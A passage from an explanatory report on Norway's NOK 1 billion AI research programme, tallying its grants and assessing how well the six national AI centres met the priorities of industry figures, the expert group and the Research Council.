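The smaller grants may explain the difference. The AI billion has also funded 25 industrial doctorates, in which a company employee does research for a PhD, and five similar doctorates in the public sector, at a total cost of NOK 62 million. The Research Council of Norway also set aside NOK 15 million for a Nordic call on responsible use of AI and NOK 1 million for a pilot project with South Korea. With six centre grants at the maximum, the total is almost NOK 1.28 billion, which Aasland may have rounded.

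Her figure probably does not include newer centres, which she mentioned separately. One of these may be a maritime centre for applied AI. According to NTNU, the Council was considering NOK 100 million for it. A separate centre for one industry is closer to what Andreassen and Ugland wanted than most of the original six are.

### Whose priorities the centres met

The six centres focus more on technology than Irgens and Krogh had feared. The centres for robots, sustainable AI and decisions mainly develop new methods, and the centre for trustworthy AI does so to a large extent. None of the six has training large general models as its main purpose, and the costs they warned about are highest for that kind of training.

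SINTEF got something very close to what it had asked for. The centre it leads with NTNU combines AI techniques to interpret measurements from physical processes, and robots also have to deal with the physical world. Aasland opened the centre for decisions in January 2026 at the energy company Equinor's offices outside Oslo, and praised the centre's industrial partnerships in the opening speech (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*).

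The result is mixed for Andreassen and Ugland. The centre for decisions lists more than fifty companies and public bodies as partners, including Equinor, Hydro and several power companies, while the centre for sustainable AI lists six. Business is clearly involved, but large industrial companies are likely to use decision support first to run existing plants more safely and cheaply. That is useful, though it is also the kind of cautious improvement the two men warned about.

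The expert group's themes reappear in the centres. The centre for trustworthy AI covers accuracy and fairness, the centre for sustainable AI works on energy use, and another centre is devoted to creativity. The requirement to combine tracks also fits with the group's view that the tracks belong together, and with the wish for cooperation between disciplines in the unsigned statement beside Pettersen's portrait.

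Research on social consequences did less well than the December plan would have allowed. The centres for learning and for creativity cover education, art and culture, and the centre for trustworthy AI covers parts of law and public administration. But no centre has democracy or elections as its main subject, and none focuses on AI's effect on the labour market as a whole, although the expert group had named all of these. Digital security, which the Council had made a priority for the technology money in December 2023, has no centre of its own.
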